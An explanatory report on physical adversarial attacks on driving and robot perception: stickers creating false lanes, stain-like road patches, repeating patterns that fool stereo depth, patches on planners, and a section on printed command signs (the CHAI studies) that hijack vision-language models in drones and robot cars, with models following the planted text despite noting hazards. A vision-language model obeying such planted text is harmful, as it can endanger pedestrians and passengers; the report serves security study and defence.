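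A car that misses a real stop sign endangers whoever is crossing, though the driver still has a chance to see the sign. A false stop sign or a false 5 km/h limit on a fast road endangers the people behind, who see the car brake on a clear road for no reason. Ma and colleagues give rear-end collisions as the main risk. An attacker who creates a false sign also doesn't have to tamper with an official one, which road authorities inspect and drivers know by sight.

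The danger of a misread sign depends on how far the car acts on the reading. European speed assistance would respond to a false 5 km/h limit with a warning or a gentle reduction in power, which the driver can override. Cruise control that adopts the limit would slow the car further unless the driver intervened. A false high limit is dangerous mainly in cars with this kind of cruise control, as in the McAfee test, and the driver has to notice that the car is speeding up.

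Self-driving software relies on signs even more heavily. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) describes a simulated planner, the part of a driving system that decides where to go and how fast, that was trained to obey signs. It complied with them in 90.3 per cent of 580 test episodes. When the researchers left the signs standing but removed the information about what each one meant, compliance fell to 28.9 per cent. At one type of crosswalk sign it stayed at 100 per cent, because the planner could rely on the road markings and the pedestrians instead. A sticker would not remove as much information as the experiment did, but the result suggests that a self-driving car will often have no second source for what a sign requires, except where something else on the road gives the same instruction.

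## Lane lines, obstacles and distance: markings that change where a car thinks things are

A misread sign gives a car the wrong rule to follow, but other markings make its software misjudge where things are. The car may then follow a lane that doesn't exist or brake for a vehicle that is still a safe distance away. To drive, the software has to find the edges of its lane and the *free space* ahead, the stretch of road with nothing standing on it. It also has to estimate the distance to whatever ends that free space. If a pattern makes a parked lorry seem 12 metres farther away than it is, the software adds 12 metres to the free space and plans a path that runs into the lorry.

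### From lane lines to steering

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design of automated lane centring, which steers a car along the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. The software crops the front camera's image to the road, and a neural network marks points along the lane lines. Ordinary code then fits a curve through each line's points, draws a path midway between the two curves and calculates the steering needed to follow it. If the network places the left line a metre too far left, the path shifts half a metre left and the car follows.

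The steering limits the damage from any single error. On the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees between one camera frame and the next. At 45 mph that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next picture arrives. But the wheel stays turned, and the drift from each turn grows with the square of the time since. As a rough upper limit, *n* consecutive frames with an error in the same direction move the car by

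$$0.3\ \text{mm}\times\left(1^2+2^2+\dots+n^2\right)$$

A lane attack that works for five frames, a quarter of a second, moves the car 16 millimetres sideways. One that works for nineteen frames, just under a second, moves it 74 centimetres, enough to put a typical car over the line on an American highway. A lane attack therefore has to work on nearly every frame for about a second, even as the car's movement changes the camera's view.

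### Stickers at a junction

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-known attempt to fool a car sold to the public. It was carried out by Keen Security Lab, the car-hacking team of the Chinese internet company Tencent, on a Tesla with software from 2018. The team first tried to make a real lane line disappear. Patches around the left-hand line removed it from the car's display, but the team judged that a driver would notice even the smallest change that worked. The researchers suspected that the line was hard to hide because Tesla had trained its network on many broken and half-covered lines.

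They then tried to create a false lane. When they added three tiny squares to the camera's image, the network reported a lane with high confidence. Small stickers on the road at a junction also worked on the moving car. With its automatic steering on, the Tesla followed the stickers as a continuation of its lane and crossed into the oncoming lane. Inventing a lane was easier than hiding one. The same is true of road signs, because a car remembers signs, which gives an attacker many chances to make it see a false one and few to hide a real one. Training on worn lines may explain both results, because a network that can complete a lane from a few faint remnants can also complete one from a few stickers.

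Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time". Tencent Keen Security Lab had shown the effect at one junction and gave no success rate, so its experiment could not establish how often a driver would need to override Autopilot. Sato and colleagues investigated whether a driver could do so in time.

### A dirty patch against the driver's reaction time

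Sato and colleagues computed patterns that look like stains on a repaired stretch of road. They used them to attack the lane centring in OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can install in ordinary cars, and had full access to its neural network. They replayed 80 recorded driving scenes, adjusting the images as the simulated car drifted. They counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. The patterns succeeded in at least 97.5 per cent of the scenes, taking 0.9 seconds or less on average.

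In a driving simulator, the team started the car from 18 positions, ten times each, on a highway and on a local road. The car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The simulated patch was 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long. A version split into separate pieces still worked in 93.8 per cent of scenes.

The last test used a real 2019 Toyota Camry on a dead-end road at 28 mph, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The researchers fed the car's software the false lane positions that the patch had produced in simulation, rather than putting a patch on the road. They had separately tested a printed miniature patch on the network under 12 lighting conditions, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the complete attack on a road.

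The Camry's safety functions did little. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detection as the steering, so the attack disabled both. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact. The automatic emergency brake never engaged. Cardboard boxes may be an unfair test of that brake, since they reflect radar weakly and such systems mostly detect vehicles and people.

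The timing is a serious answer to Tesla, though slightly overstated. The attack counted as a success once the car crossed the lane line, which took only 28.5 centimetres on a local road, and crossing the line hurts nobody if the next lane is empty. A driver with both hands on the wheel might also feel the car pull and resist in less than 2.5 seconds. But many drivers will have stopped paying close attention after the system has steered well for an hour.

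There appears to be no published test of either attack on a current-generation car, and driving software has changed a great deal since 2020. The 97.5 per cent figure is a white-box result from replayed recordings of one system, so it does not measure the danger to today's cars.

### Measuring distance with two cameras

A single camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. A toy car close by and a real one far off can fill the same pixels. A neural network can still estimate distance from one picture, because it has learned how large cars usually look and where on the road they usually stand. *Stereo vision* uses geometry instead. Two cameras sit side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between their pictures than a distant one, as a finger does when you look at it with one eye and then the other:

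$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

Here *Z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, *B* is the gap between them in metres and *d* is the shift in pixels, or *disparity*. Suppose *fB* is 300. A shift of 30 pixels puts the object 10 metres away, and a shift of 5 pixels puts it at 60 metres. Small errors in *d* matter much more at long range. If the measured shift is one pixel too small, an object at 10 metres appears to be at 10.3 metres, and one at 60 metres appears to be at 75. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule that the precision of stereo worsens with the square of the distance.

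The arithmetic is trivial once *d* is known, so the difficulty lies in finding which pixel in the right-hand picture shows the same point as a given pixel in the left-hand one. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, divide the usual method into four stages. The software describes the neighbourhood of each pixel and compares it with neighbourhoods in the other picture. This gives a *matching cost* for every possible shift, which is low where the two look alike. It then smooths the costs, because neighbouring points on a surface tend to be at similar distances, and finally settles on a shift. In its simplest form, the last stage picks the shift with the lowest cost:

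$$d^{*}(x)=\arg\min_{d}\,C(x,d)$$

where *C*(*x*, *d*) is the cost of matching pixel *x* on the left with pixel *x* − *d* on the right.

Stripes spoil this. If a pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then one stripe looks like the next, and the cost repeats too. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write it as

$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for every whole number *n*. In the example, the true shift is 30 pixels and the distance 10 metres. With stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 match about as well, and those correspond to 15 metres and 7.5 metres. Within the striped area, the two pictures really are consistent with all three answers. People can experience the same thing with patterned wallpaper, which sometimes seems to float in front of the wall.

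Bright lights can cause a similar mismatch. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how strong light sources leave two similar bright spots in the stereo pictures. The software pairs the spots as if they were one object and reports an obstacle close to the camera that doesn't exist.

### The pattern on the back of the car

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026), written for the computer security conference ACM CCS, describes an attack that uses repeating patterns to make stereo cameras measure distance wrongly. Designing the patterns took no machine learning. On the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The researchers also tested the attack on a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks.

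In a driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the rear of a car, which made the vehicle behind underestimate its distance to part of that car. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second. Causing a collision would require a longer deception, because the obstacle would have to seem far away until it was too late for braking to help.

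Unlike a poster, a projector needs someone to aim it, competes with daylight, and leaves no pattern for the police to find once it is off. The result mainly concerns drones, robots and some cars, not all cars, because many driver-assistance systems also rely on a single front camera.

Xing and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with printed patches. They put a plain repeating texture on a small patch 7 metres from the camera, and RAFT-Stereo, a strong neural network for stereo matching, estimated its distance as 7.1 metres. They also tried an earlier method of computing repeated textures as a physical patch, and it failed to fool an Intel RealSense, the same make as Bhupathiraju and colleagues' second camera.

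The two findings are consistent because the true distance is always among the answers a repeating pattern allows. Repetition alone makes the true and false matches score almost equally well, and the software can choose between them using the pattern's surroundings, such as the edge of the patch, the bodywork beside it or the road below. When the patch is small, the smoothing stage spreads the distance of those surroundings into it. To get a wrong answer, the attacker has to make the software favour a false match. Xing and colleagues did so by changing the arrangement of the repeated texture, after which the network put the same patch at 14.1 metres, twice its real distance. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace their attack to the way cameras sample a scene in pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. Small rounding differences at these steps can make a false match score slightly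 better than the true one.

So a striped T-shirt will not usually shift a pedestrian's estimated position by five metres. A pattern chosen to exploit the matching process can cause much larger errors, even without covering the whole scene.

Such patterns seem to transfer between systems unusually well. Liu and colleagues computed patches pixel by pixel against nine stereo networks and tested each on the other eight. Transfer was poor in 85 to 100 per cent of the 72 pairs, depending on which stage of the matching they attacked, much as the road-sign tests would suggest. They then searched among simple visual patterns and found some that fooled networks they had not used in the search. On a small ground vehicle with stereo cameras, in poor light, these patterns produced badly wrong shifts for more than 40 per cent of the pixels on the patch, while the computed patches had almost no effect.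 Repetition violates an assumption that nearly every stereo system relies on, so keeping a model secret protects a manufacturer less here than it does with signs.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, covered an entire car in a computed camouflage so that stereo software would assign it the distance of the background. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the effect on a full driving system, the camouflage scored between 0.62 and 0.76 against five networks, while earlier patch methods never scored above 0.17 and a random texture scored 0. The team also designed a version meant to make the car seem nearer and so provoke sudden braking. Both versions require repainting the whole vehicle, which costs more than applying a sticker and makes the car look very odd.

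### Patches aimed at the planner

Some newer driving systems use an *end-to-end planner*, a network that takes the camera pictures and returns a path, instead of separate stages for lanes, obstacles and steering. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied four such planners in *Off the Rails*. All four choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, in one case 16,384 of them. The network scores every candidate, and the car takes the highest-scoring one without a further check on whether it runs through another vehicle.

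Errors here are abrupt. If the safe path scores 0.62 and a path into the car ahead scores 0.58, a disturbance that raises the second score by 0.05 switches the choice to the dangerous path, even though the network's view of the scene has barely changed. The team's attack, DERAIL, looks for such disturbances. It rewards patterns that make the car's chosen path continue forward regardless of traffic, leave the road or include sudden braking.

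The researchers tested DERAIL on recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, either simulating a patch on a nearby vehicle or altering the front camera's pixels directly. The table gives the share of scenes in which its path led to a collision that was the planner's fault.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch | Altered camera pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 38.4% |
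| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 25.8% |

The last column comes from a separate run, in which the planners collided in 1.0 to 11.3 per cent of scenes without any attack. Its figures are alarming, but a sticker can't produce them, because the attacker has to change the picture after the camera has taken it. That requires existing access to the car's electronics.

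The patches matter most for the street, and their effect ranged from a tenfold rise in collisions on DiffusionDrive to almost nothing on GTRS-DP. Those figures are probably near the upper limit for such patches, because the attacker knew each planner completely, the patch covered half of the other vehicle's outline in the image, and the patches were never printed. I would ignore the attack success rates in the same tests, because a patch of random texture "succeeded" in 45 per cent of cases against DiffusionDrive, compared with 69 per cent for the computed one. In a single drive, the DERAIL patch also doubled DiffusionDrive's collision rate, from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent. All the collision rates for that drive are multiples of one twelfth, so the number of scenes with collisions may only have risen from two to four.

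### What lidar, radar and maps can correct

*Lidar* measures distance by timing how long laser pulses take to bounce back. Ink changes how strongly a surface reflects the pulse but not how long the light takes to return, so a striped lorry 10 metres away is still measured as 10 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves, less precisely, and also measures speed. It struggles with stationary objects, because their echoes are hard to separate from those of bridges, barriers and parked cars.

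Neither sensor is much help against a false lane, because the sticker really is where it seems to be and the mistake is in reading it as a lane line. Sato and colleagues point out that lidar can find lane paint by its reflection, but a reflective sticker might look like paint to it too. A stored map would be a better check, since it would show no such lane at that junction. However, Sato and colleagues note that somebody has to keep the map accurate for every road, and that small errors in the car's estimate of its own position cause mismatches between real lane lines and the map. When they wrote, ordinary driver-assistance systems generally used neither lidar nor detailed maps.

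Some cars build a map of lanes and road edges from their sensors as they drive. Anything that misleads the sensors also affects the map, so the map can't serve as an independent check on them. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how cheap, inconspicuous roadside interference can corrupt such maps. Stored maps have a different weakness because the car has to know where it is on them. Many self-driving vehicles work out their position with lidar, and *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) reports misleading that step by physical means on three lidars, with 16, 64 and 128 laser lines, in recorded data, in driving software and in a real setting.

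A car with more than one sensor also needs a rule for when their readings conflict. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, a pattern that makes a car seem too near will still cause needless braking. If it brakes only when both detect one, that attack fails, but a pattern that hides a lorry from the camera will stop the car from braking even when the lidar detects the lorry. Designers can set different rules for different speeds and obstacles, but no rule removes both errors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues included a model that combines stereo pictures with lidar among the targets of their attack.

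A car with only cameras is more exposed because it has no other kind of sensor to measure distance. In a widely watched video from March 2025, the American engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober sent a Tesla on Autopilot towards a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it, and the car drove through it. A vehicle with lidar stopped at the same wall. This is weak evidence. The test involved one wall, which would have been dangerous without the painting, and one Tesla, which was running Autopilot rather than the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. The lidar came from a firm that sells it, and viewers noticed that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact.

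Research on flat images gives better support to the idea that markings can make a car misjudge distance. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes with flat artwork and objects that look three-dimensional. These images fooled leading methods that use one camera, two cameras or several views. The failure with two cameras is surprising, because the shift between the two views should show that a painting is flat. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested twelve depth networks on 404 real photographs, some of them showing pictures on a screen, and the scenes fooled the networks in 33.4 per cent of cases. A second view from 63 millimetres to the side, about the distance between human eyes, was enough to distinguish real depth from illusion in only a minority of the photographs.

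### The same errors without an attacker

Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida work, thinks deliberate attacks are not the main concern. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), she notes that such errors can happen naturally, for example when a camera faces a fence with regular stripes. For this reason, her team has proposed repairs to the matching itself. A fence will rarely have the worst possible spacing at the worst possible distance, but a car passes thousands of fences and may never encounter an attacker with a projector.

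Ordinary conditions can disrupt lane detection too. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), on lane keeping in cars now in use, cites track and road studies in which the paint's reflectivity, its contrast with the road and rainfall all affected lane detection. Keen Lab also praised Tesla's lane detection only for roads without strong light, rain, snow or sand. Manufacturers can more easily justify fixing a fault that fences and rain also trigger than one that only an attacker can trigger, and they would find it harder to blame someone else for any crash it causes.

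## Printed words that vision-language models take as commands

Stripes and stains mislead a car by making its software measure an image wrongly. A *vision-language model* is a newer kind of software that takes images and text together and answers in words or actions. It can read a sign perfectly and still go wrong by following the words as a command. Researchers are putting such models into drones, robots and experimental cars because they can often handle situations they weren't trained for. For example, a car with such a model could stop at a handwritten "Road closed" board that no ordinary sign-recognition system has learned. The same ability lets strangers give the car instructions on printed signs.

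### Pictures and orders in one channel

An ordinary detector can return only boxes, labels and scores, whatever is written on the objects in front of it, but a vision-language model can return any text. Its vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers that the language part of the model can process alongside words. The language part then computes an answer from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the picture together. Nothing reliably marks the instructions and request as commands and the picture as mere information, so a sentence in the picture can affect the answer much as a typed one would.

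Chatbots have a similar weakness, called *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document that the chatbot will read. With *visual prompt injection*, the attacker puts the instruction where a camera will see it.

A self-driving car cannot ignore all writing, because some signs come from road authorities and should override what the passenger asked for. But most writing along a road comes from advertisers and other strangers, and the same words sending traffic to the right could lead a car round a roadblock or off a cliff. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *trust boundary confusion*. In its tests on edited street photographs, a model told to drive ahead turned right because of an advertisement, and in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

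A sign printed with a command relies on the model's ability to read, which improves from one generation to the next. Anyone can write such a sign, whereas no person could devise by hand the pixel combinations that an adversarial pattern exploits.

Chang and colleagues found that image noise computed to fool one model transfers poorly to others. Their faint noise made Qwen2.5-VL follow the attacker's plan for an image-editing task in up to 94 per cent of cases. The same kind of noise worked in at most 14 per cent of cases on InternVL3 and about 1 per cent on GPT-4o. Printed words avoid this problem because all three models read English.

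### The CHAI experiments

The main study of such signs is CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", by Luis Burbano, Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes two steps. A generative AI model first searches for effective wording, and then software adjusts how the text looks. The search is for the sign *π* that works in as many pictures as possible:

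$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(q,\,g(I_i,\pi))=y_i\big]$$

Here *I*ᵢ is one of *n* pictures, *g* adds the sign to it, *q* is the question the drone or car asks its model, and *f* is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives *y*ᵢ, the answer the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only the model's answers, so the attack is black-box. A white-box version, tested on one model, worked no better.

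Designing a sign using many pictures helps it work on new ones, much as simulating many views does in expectation over transformation. Signs tailored to single scenes of a drone landing worked 84 per cent of the time on those scenes and 48 per cent on new ones. A sign designed for many scenes at once worked 68 per cent of the time on the scenes used to design it and 71 per cent on new ones.

The team tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, a smaller public model, using more than a hundred pictures in all. In the landing test, which used pictures from a simulator, a drone in an emergency asks the model which of two rooftops is safer. One is empty, and the other is full of people and has the attacker's sign on it. The driving test used real street photographs and DriveLM, a system that asks the model a series of questions about six camera views to arrive at an action. In one scene, the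 car is waiting while pedestrians cross, and the attacker wants it to move. In the third test, a drone searches for a missing police car, and the attacker labels an ordinary car to match the search.

For the fourth test, the team placed printed signs in a university corridor, where a small robot car followed the model's driving commands. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer. The first three rows cover pictures the team had not used to design the signs.

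| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Police-car search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the driving test, InternVL2.5 gave the dangerous answer a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than InternVL2.5 without a sign and far more with one. The team attributes this to GPT-4o being better at reading text.

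The figures in the press come from the pictures used to design the signs. UC Santa Cruz gives 95.5 per cent for tracking, 81.8 for driving and 68.1 for landing. The team's detailed results give the same figure for driving, but about 92 per cent for tracking and 73 for landing. These small differences probably come from successive rounds of the same experiments.

In a separate landing test, a simulated drone flew the whole approach, with the view and the light changing as it descended. It could land on a clear roof or one strewn with debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris in 92 per cent of runs with one. That rate is higher than the 68 or 73 per cent for still pictures, but the scenes and the simulator were different, so the difference does not show that movement helps the attacker.

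In that test, GPT-4o's stated reason for its choice was that nothing explicitly favoured the clear roof. The robot car's model output a warning that the car might hit an obstacle if it moved, then cited the sign as a reason to go. So even when a model detects a hazard, the writing can outweigh it.

The police-car result is the least surprising of the four. A person looking down from a helicopter might also mistake an ordinary car with police lettering for a police car, so part of that 91 per cent is plain disguise.

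Most of these results are model-level. In the driving test, the model answered questions about photographs without controlling a car. The simulated flight and robot car tests were closer to system-level tests, but in both, the model's answer led directly to movement, with no second system to block it.

### What changes the success rate

The choice of words mattered most in the CHAI tests, but a sign's appearance could still decide whether it worked. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes a sign that failed in one pair of colours and worked in another with the same wording. Cardenas says the team does not know why. The attacks also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. In one scene with a real stop sign, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign instead.

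In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who does not know what the user will ask. They tested printed signs on ten models, all now old, in simulated streets and buildings. Most of the success rates were above 70 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, followed the signs only 16 to 35 per cent of the time, perhaps because it read text in pictures poorly. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, signs meant to disrupt navigation worked 80 to 98 per cent of the time on six of the models. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the word the attacker wanted, which is easier than making a vehicle drive somewhere dangerous.

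Chang and colleagues got much lower figures. They gave each of seven models an explicit instruction from the user, added conflicting text to the picture and checked whether the resulting plan followed the instruction or the text. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed misleading text in 8 per cent of cases and helpful text, such as a warning, in 65 per cent. GPT-5 could read the words, but it followed misleading text in none of the cases and helpful text in 3.7 per cent.

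The two sets of results differ mainly because the tests were designed differently. Chang and colleagues' basic attack put small plain text in a corner of the picture, without any search for effective wording. Changing the wording raised GPT-4o's average for misleading text to at most 29 per cent in the image-editing tests. The CHAI signs were produced by a long automated search and placed where they mattered, on the roof or beside the car's path. A passenger's firm instruction probably protects a system better than an open question such as which roof is safer, which makes the model more likely to use text in the picture as a hint.

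GPT-5's result is reassuring about attacks but worrying about real warnings. A robot that never acts on writing can't be hijacked by a poster, but it will also ignore a wet-paint notice and pick up the toy beside it, as an arm running on GPT-4o did in one of Chang and colleagues' demonstrations. None of these studies covers the newest models, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is so wide that the old percentages are not reliable estimates for them.

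### Computed patches on driving models

Adversarial patterns can also target vision-language models. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three research models that drive from camera pictures and explain their decisions in words. In a simulator, they put a computed patch on the advertising panel of a bus shelter in a scene where the car approached a pedestrian at 30 km/h. On a simulated highway, they put a patch on a billboard to make the model recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

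The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5 to 76 per cent of frames with a patch, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 per cent without one. On average, the errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart, or at least three seconds. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 25 metres in that time, more than it needs to stop. A tracker that tolerates a few missed frames would not help, although trackers defeated many of the sticker attacks on ordinary detectors.

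At the crossing, without the patch, 92 per cent of Dolphins' scene descriptions included the pedestrian; with it, 21 per cent did. With the patch, LeapVAD's descriptions still included the pedestrian in 48 per cent of frames, but it recommended driving on in 68 per cent. Those two figures add up to 116, so it did both in at least 16 per cent of frames.

Carmakers rarely disclose their models, so it matters whether a patch made for one model also fools others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) tried each patch on all three models. The table gives the share of frames in which the model made the dangerous recommendation at the crossing.

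| Patch computed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

On the highway, the patches worked on models they were not made for in 62 to 74 per cent of frames. The paper's headline range of 73 to 91 per cent comes from dividing a patch's success rate on another model by its rate on the model it was made for. The calculation for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive uses the wrong divisor. The correct ratio is slightly above 100 per cent, so the patch worked as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD.

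This is far better transfer than road-sign stickers achieved on real cars, and I would be cautious about expecting it on real streets. The team computed and tested each patch in the same simulated scene, with only five runs per combination. The comparison runs had no patch at all, so an ordinary bright advertisement in the same panel might produce some of the same effect. The two studies also disagree, although they use almost the same scenes. OmniDrive's rate at the crossing is 71.8 per cent in one and 84.4 in the other. LeapVAD is the easiest of the three to fool on the highway in one study and the hardest in the other, so neither ranking of the designs deserves much trust.

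The Santa Cruz team's results with patches suggest the opposite. On the drone-landing task, a computed patch covering 5.5 per cent of the picture fooled another public model, LLaVA, in only 10 per cent of cases, and one covering 64 per cent fooled it in 40 per cent. The Clemson patch at the bus shelter filled less than 1 per cent of the picture when the car had to brake. Different models and tasks may explain the contrast, and testing a printed patch in front of a real camera would help settle the question. The Clemson team hasn't tried this yet but names it as the next step.

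### Which machines would obey a sign

No published test has shown a car on sale obeying a written command of this kind. When Ismail asked the industry about the risk in February 2026, a source inside a self-driving company said that vision-language models had not yet been used on their own to control a production car. Mobileye said the attack was a concern only for a system that relied solely on such a model for sensing and control, and that its own system combines several AI models with separate safety rules. Both sources have a stake in the question, one is anonymous, and the situation may have changed since.

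Ling and colleagues give a technical reason for this. Vision-language models are too slow for the safety-critical part of driving, so developers mostly use them as assistants that describe a scene, answer questions or help engineers understand what a car did. A false answer therefore reaches a person or another program before it can affect how the car moves. If a phone assistant reads a planted sign and sends a shopper to the wrong end of a mall, the harm is minor.

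As one protection, Mobileye compares the camera with radar and lidar and follows the majority. That should work well against a sign that directs a car into a pedestrian, because radar and lidar cannot read text and both will detect a body in the road. It helps much less when a sign sends a car the wrong way down an empty one-way street, because all the sensors correctly detect a clear road. Only a map or a stored rule can catch that mistake. Mobileye also has crowdsourced maps, which can reduce the weight given to a new sign that other vehicles did not follow. This would help against a planted sign, but the first car to pass it has no data from other vehicles, and genuine roadworks signs are also new, so newness alone does not show that a sign is fake.

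Drones and robots are more exposed than cars. Some commercial drone controllers already let a vision-language model issue commands, which is why the Santa Cruz team tested off-the-shelf models. Their studies do not identify a drone in service that picks its landing site this way, so the landing test shows what could go wrong with a design that people can build today. Chang and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen, a model the Santa Cruz team had not used, and it also chose the occupied roof. They cite Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as an example of such models being used in real robots. Writing can also mislead security cameras that use these models to describe what they film, though the result would be a false report instead of a crash.

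Cardenas expects vision-language models to play "a major role" in future robots, especially those meant to deal with people, which is the best reply to the industry's reassurance. The models are attractive where rules and maps don't cover the situation, such as at a road closure or a crash scene, so a car would rely on them when its other checks are weakest. Rafay Baloch, founder of the security firm RedSec Labs, called the CHAI results "a wake-up call, not a crisis", which seems right for cars in early 2026.

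### What a passer-by would notice

For a model to read ordinary lettering, the lettering must be legible to people too. Ling and colleagues tested this by shrinking the object that carried the text and asking ten volunteers to rate the text's legibility from 1 to 5. In the simulated city, when the object filled 5 per cent of the picture, GPT-4o followed the text in 84 per cent of cases and the volunteers rated it 4. At 3 per cent, success fell to 8 per cent and the rating to 2. Other models stopped following the text at larger sizes.

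These are large objects for a street. For a camera with a 90-degree view, 5 per cent of the picture at a distance of 10 metres is about 11 square metres, roughly the size of a double garage door. A narrower lens or a sharper model would reduce the size needed, but a small note on a lamp post would not have worked on the models in this test unless the camera came very close.

People can read a sign without finding it suspicious. A poster with a short official-sounding phrase blends in with the other signs on the street, and a pedestrian who reads it has no reason to think that a machine will act on it. The volunteers rated whether they could read the text but were not asked whether they would report it. Writing the text in a language that few local people know would hide its meaning from most of them. Cardenas's group plans to study which attacks people fail to notice.

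One drawback of the signs for an attacker is that an investigator can read their purpose. A computed patch hides its purpose but usually looks like coloured noise. That may be changing, since Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures and still misdirect robot arms. In black-box tests, their patches succeeded in 79 to 86 per cent of simulated trials on average. An unaltered picture in the same place scored 39.5 per cent by the same measure, and no picture at all scored 23.5 per cent, so some of the disruption came from putting something unfamiliar in front of the robot.

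## Clothing and patterns that hide people from detectors

The signs, stains and posters described so far stay in place while a machine passes them. People wear patterned clothing to avoid being detected as they walk past a fixed camera. Wang and colleagues showed in simulated collisions that a patterned shirt can also hide a pedestrian from a car, but most research on clothing concerns surveillance.

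### What a wearer gains

Street and shop cameras record far more video than anyone watches, so their owners rely on software to find the important moments. Most of that software starts from the box that a person detector draws around each person. Trackers need the boxes to follow somebody through a shop. Search tools store a description of whatever is inside each box, such as "adult, red coat, 14.32", so that a guard or police officer can later search for everyone in a red coat. An alarm meant to detect people entering a yard goes off when the detector's box enters it.

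If the detector draws no box around a person, nobody gets an alert, and a later search for red coats will miss that person even if they wore one. The recording usually remains, but only somebody who knows when and where to look is likely to find them in it.

Some cameras that people don't think of as watching pedestrians also run person detection. Many American police forces use roadside cameras from Flock Safety to read number plates. Hackers took one down in 2026 and passed its data to journalists, who found software on it that "explicitly detects people", according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* The software logs each person's position in the picture and its confidence that the object is a person, according to TheBlaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026).

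### A flat card, then a moving shirt

Hiding a person from a detector is harder than hiding a stop sign because people vary more in appearance. The same pattern has to work on a tall man in a coat and a child on a scooter. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, Thys and colleagues (2019) were, as far as they knew, the first to try it. They computed a patch that significantly lowered the accuracy of the detector YOLO v2. The patch also worked when they filmed it, but they had printed it on cardboard, which stays flat, unlike clothing.

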